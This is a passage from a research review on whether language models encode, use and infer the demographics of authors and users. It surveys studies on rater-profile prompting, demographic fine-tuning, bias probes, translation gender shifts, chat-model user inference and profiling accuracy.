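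The average effect of a profile can also hide differences between groups of raters. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness with those of groups of human raters. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's spread of answers on a five-point scale matched the group's. Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. For the 12 instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but the match improved slightly for white raters and men and worsened for others. On offensiveness, it fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for women.

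Women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, yet telling an instruction-tuned model that the rater was a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. The model applied a stereotype where there was almost no difference to reproduce. Base models had rated comments as too offensive to begin with, and most profiles lowered their ratings whichever group they named, so the base models' gains don't prove better knowledge of those groups. Age profiles had no reliable effect on instruction-tuned models in any bracket.

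The best case for prompting comes from a different task, estimating a group's average reaction. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic. They compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 people in each group for each of 120 comments. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. Individual opinions vary a lot, so this is useful when ratings are expensive.

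A model could do well on this test just by judging how toxic most people find a comment, without distinguishing between genders. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could predict how the gap between women's and men's reactions varied across comments. A model that gave the same answer for both genders would show no correlation with the real gap. The best of 19 models reached a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people estimating their own gender's reaction and 0.35 for people estimating the other's, and these differences were not significant. On the gap between men and non-binary people, human estimates reached 0.31 and were significantly better than those of most models. So the best models, like people, can predict how women's and men's reactions differ, but only weakly.

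### Training on stated demographics

Prompting might fail only because the models haven't been trained to use a profile. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which Hovy co-wrote, tested this by training Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings from some 2,600 people. The five tasks covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version of the model saw only the text. Others also saw the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

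The demographics improved predictions on new texts rated by people from the training data. Each rater's identifying number improved predictions much more, and adding demographics to it gave no further improvement. For raters who were not in the training data, the demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced the apparent success to raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. Such a profile identifies one person, so the model can learn that person's habits. There was no consistent gain for raters with common profiles. SocioProbe's Facebook results may have the same problem.

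Demographics can help a model predict the ratings of new people on some subjects. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B on half the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. They measured how much information about a rater lowered the model's average loss, which is the same kind of loss that MDL adds up. Demographics clearly helped on a survey of American political opinion, because they included party affiliation. On hate speech and toxicity, the benefit was small and not significant. The survey also had about 10,000 raters, compared with 864 and 160 in the other two datasets, so the model could learn group patterns from far more people. In all three datasets, a person's earlier ratings helped more than demographics.

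### Checking an adapted model

Anyone who adapts a model to gender or age should also train a second copy on the same texts, from the same starting point and for the same length of time, but without the demographic labels. Only the adapted model's improvement over this copy can count as a benefit of the labels. A third copy, trained with the labels shuffled among the authors, would show whether adding a second training task helps even when the labels are uninformative. For a model that is given a profile of the author in its prompt, the equivalent control is a profile of the same length that describes someone else. Each test should use people absent from the training data and report a separate score for each group.

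## Checking whether encoded demographics lead to bias or profiling

SocioProbe tests only whether a probe can recover an author's gender from a model's representations (encoding). Whether the model's output depends on this information (use) and whether that dependence leaves someone worse off (harm) each need separate evidence. For example, a program that sorts job applications could encode an applicant's gender and never use it, or use it harmlessly to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" in a reply.

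To test whether a model uses encoded demographics, researchers change or remove that information inside the model and check whether the output changes. They can test for harm without access to the model's internals by comparing outcomes between groups, such as error rates or recommended salaries. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), for example, 18 model endpoints rated fictional applicants who differed in gender, race, age, citizenship and education. Each attribute had two values, which gives 32 profiles, and every model rated each profile ten times. The effect of gender is the difference between the woman's and the man's average rating, averaged over the 16 combinations of the other attributes. The result in the title is a reason not to assume in advance which group a model puts at a disadvantage. But the profiles state all the attributes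 outright, so the test doesn't show whether a model would infer them from someone's writing.

### Translations that change how an author sounds

A system can treat groups differently without producing any prejudiced sentences. Hovy and colleagues reported a possible case in 2020, using Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate customer reviews from Trustpilot. They took about 400 reviews in each of five languages. Women wrote half of the reviews in each language (48% in Italian), and the reviewers' ages matched the country's population. The researchers had the Dutch, French, German and Italian reviews translated into English, and the English ones into the other four languages.

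For each language, they also trained classifiers to predict an author's gender and age from short sequences of characters in about 5,000 other reviews. The gender classifiers were mediocre (F1 between 62 and 66), but they labeled close to the right share of the original reviews as women's. The table shows that share in percent, with the translations in the order Google, Bing, DeepL. The share was 49% for the original English reviews.

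| Language | Original reviews | Translated into English | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 48 | 37, 35, 35 | 59, 58, 58 |
| French | 47 | 49, 48, 49 | 49, 52, 54 |
| Italian | 47 | 37, 43, 36 | 45, 44, 41 |
| Dutch | 49 | 47, 47, 44 | 40, 43, 40 |

Hovy and colleagues concluded that translation makes authors sound older and more male on average. The share of authors classified as women was significantly too low in nine of the 24 translations and significantly too high in three, all from English into German. The age result comes mainly from translations into English, where the classifier placed too many authors in their fifties. They suggest that the training data contain too much writing by older men, which would produce the effect without anyone intending it.

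The German results cast doubt on that explanation, because if the systems simply wrote like older men, English reviews should also sound more male when translated into German. Perhaps German reviewers of both sexes write in ways that the English classifier associates with men, which would explain the shifts in both directions. Human translations of the same reviews would help settle this, but the study had none. It also didn't examine the systems' internals or measure any effect on readers. The harm is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. For instance, a company that estimates its customers' gender from translated reviews might undercount women.

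### Whether recoverable gender and biased behaviour move together

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, measured gender encoding and biased behaviour in the same models. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, using either the original data or a version altered to reduce bias. They then measured how far an MDL probe could compress the gender labels, where greater compression means that gender is easier to recover.

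Their measures of bias include the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the difference in how well the model recognises its male and female members. After measuring bias, they froze the rest of the model and retrained its final classification layer on the original data.

| Training data | Compression of gender labels | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
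| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the bias but left gender almost as easy to recover, and most of the bias came back with a new final layer. A model that shows little bias on one task can therefore still be at risk of bias on the next. Removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to recover but barely reduced this measure of bias. Across nine measures of bias, compression explained between 0.1% and 35% of the variation before retraining, so compression and bias are only loosely related in this task.

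Compression and the performance gap were much more closely related in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Orgad and colleagues compared performance on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with performance on sentences that contradict them. Adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped cut compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the performance gap from 6.63 to 2.30 F1 points. Compression explained 82% of the variation in this gap. However, the models fall into two clusters, those trained with the swapped copies and those trained without them, and a difference between two clusters can produce a high figure by itself. The probe also predicted the stereotypical gender of job titles in the same sentences used to test for bias, so some of the agreement came from the study's design.

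Both tasks concern the gender of people described in a text, not its author, so they are only indirect evidence about SocioProbe. In one directly relevant control, a RoBERTa with random weights compressed the gender labels of the biographies by a factor of 5.61, more than the model trained on the original data. The names and pronouns in the biographies are probably enough to allow this without training, so SocioProbe's lack of an untrained baseline is a serious gap.

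Experiments that alter a model's internals also show that the amount of demographic information a model encodes does not determine how biased it is. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender information in the input word vectors of a small, older kind of language model changed bias in later tasks. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B, which reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising demographics from names. For education, removing one set of features increased bias overall. Bias can therefore be reduced without deleting everything a probe can find, and deleting it all might not reduce bias.

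### What chat models infer about their users

SocioProbe tested no chat models. Later studies of chat models also test whether the demographics a model encodes affect its answers, but most of them use invented conversations, whereas SocioProbe used texts by real people.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal "user model" in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on the resulting conversations. The best probes identified the attribute in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations.

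These scores don't establish that the model represents its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations and reached 92% to 98%. The role-players had been told which attribute to show, so the text itself gives it away. Garg proposes judging a probe's score *S* against a floor *F*, which simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling *C*, the best score the full input allows:

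$$U = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

For SocioProbe's public figures, if the floor is the word-count score of 80.3 and the ceiling is 100, *U* is (80.68 − 80.3) / (100 − 80.3), or about 0.02. This is a rough illustration because the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

Chen and colleagues have better evidence in their second experiment, which altered the representations. They added a direction *v*, taken from a probe's weights, to the model's internal numbers *x* with strength *N*:

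$$x' = x + N v$$

They did this in ten layers while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then compared answers produced under opposite settings, such as high and low status, and matched them to the right group for 93% to 100% of the questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model originally offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low status, it said there were no direct flights. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use, since a strong push might work like adding "this user is poor" to the prompt.

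Removing a signal that arises naturally is a better test. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations on the same subjects. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user, such as foods or cultural references, and the other contained neutral remarks. Both ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was white changed none significantly. For the hints about Black users, the size of the internal change correlated with the change in the films' plots (0.49 to 0.82, depending on the model). Removing the corresponding direction could suppress the effect, often better than an instruction to ignore demographics, but its selectivity varied by model and attribute.

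If removing the signal's direction from the model changes its answers, that is good evidence that the signal affects them, but weaker evidence that it represents the user. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because of the topic, without the model classifying the person. The direction is derived from hints like this one, so it could contain information about the topic or the user.

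Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, reduced this ambiguity by training their probes only on introductions in which users stated their identity or gave no information. They then applied the probes to conversations about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of conversations labeled "Asian" from 7.4% to 98.8% in Gemma 2 9B and from zero to 24.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another one, the probe on Llama still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

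The probes are imperfect, since for Llama and Gemma they drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations. But some of the models' answers changed too. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture". Asking the models directly about the user's identity would have missed this, because they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. Steering the models towards the stated identity largely corrected the problem, but steering them towards "no information" led to answers that mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

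A model with a stable picture of its user should answer similarly whether it reads the user's profile or infers the same facts from a conversation. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 invented profiles and matching career-advice dialogues. Six models answered 18 questions about values in both settings. Larger differences in age or education produced larger differences in answers, but the answers based on a profile were only 0% to 10% closer to those based on its matching dialogue than to those based on another person's dialogue. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, did best. These results give little support to the idea of a stable picture, though the measure is crude because it counts how often a model chose each option and ignores which question the option belonged to.

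### Real conversations and real differences in advice

The evidence of bias is weakest in the most realistic data. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics after reading real people's conversations with chatbots. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, but individual conversations could move the recommendation by up to $20,000.

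Gemma's salary recommendations depended more on topic than on demographic group. Recommendations for two users with different topics differed by $1,677 on average if the users belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they did not. When the topic was the same, the average difference was $1,483 within a group and $1,508 between groups. But younger users talk about job searches more often, and those conversations lead to lower recommended salaries, so a model can disadvantage young people without inferring anyone's age. Removing an internal age signal would not fix that, but comparing outcomes across age groups would detect it.

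Stating a user's background can do clearer harm by making a model's answers less accurate. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B received short user biographies before factual questions. All three models, which newer ones have since replaced, answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States.

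*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared internal measures with outputs and concluded that output tests underestimate the demographic associations in models. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's score depends on the amount of data, the shape of the representations and the share of texts with any demographic evidence, so a low score may mean that the test was too weak rather than that the associations are absent.

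### How well models can profile people

Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge that their data could be used for harm, such as profiling users, and explicitly discourage predicting sensitive attributes for harmful purposes. That won't stop people who intend harm, but SocioProbe gives them little beyond what they could already learn from word counts. Current chat models are a greater concern because they need no labeled examples or special training, so anyone can paste in a text and ask about its author.

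In a 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how well Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, could identify users' attributes from 7,481 conversations between 1,500 people and chatbots. The scores are F1, averaged so that they roughly equal the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
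| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

The model beat the simple guess only on gender and English proficiency. The test ran without the model's step-by-step reasoning and used one conversation at a time, so it doesn't set an upper limit on how accurately a model could infer these traits. A profiler could combine years of someone's posts or act only on the most confident guesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that earlier research found models close to human performance on social media posts.

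High accuracy figures should also be compared with a simple guess. Chen and colleagues' dashboard displays a chatbot's estimates of its user. In a study with 19 volunteers, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. But all the volunteers were adults with degrees, and 11 were women, so always answering "adult, college-educated, woman" would have scored about 86%, assuming nobody was over 64. The estimates were also less accurate for women than for men (58.6% against 70.4% over all turns).

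### Whether to model demographics at all

The case for modelling demographics, like the case for adaptation, rests on fairness. A model may handle some groups' language badly, and nobody can detect this without knowing the writers' demographics. Hovy and colleagues could compare the translations of women's and men's reviews only because the reviews had gender labels. Critics can reply that auditors can check a system for unfairness without the system inferring each user's gender. With the right controls, adapting to gender or age has improved results by about half a point at best, so the fairness argument is stronger for auditing than for adaptation.

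The most direct objection to inferring users' backgrounds is stereotyping. Karadal and Kekulluoglu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, warn that such inference reduces users to "feature vectors" and can reinforce existing biases. Defenders can answer that people sometimes want what the stereotype predicts. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have preferred advice based on his actual gender. Asking him would have solved the problem without any inference, as long as the model then kept to his answer.

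Seven of the 19 volunteers worried about privacy, and some of them feared targeted advertising. One response is the dashboard, which shows users the model's estimate and lets them correct it. One volunteer said she would rather see and adjust the estimate than have it stay hidden. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether it affects the answers. But correcting the estimate means confirming sensitive facts, and another volunteer pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy setting their status to "low".

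Binary gender categories leave some people out. Lauscher and colleagues reply that two categories can still give an initial understanding of how language varies. That is reasonable for a study of averages but not for a product that classifies individuals. Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category because their generated conversations and classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. They score "male" and "female" separately, so both scores can at least be low. But in the 2025 tests with stereotyped topics, Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped gender over the stated one for users who had introduced themselves as non-binary, an error that tests without a non-binary category would not have revealed.
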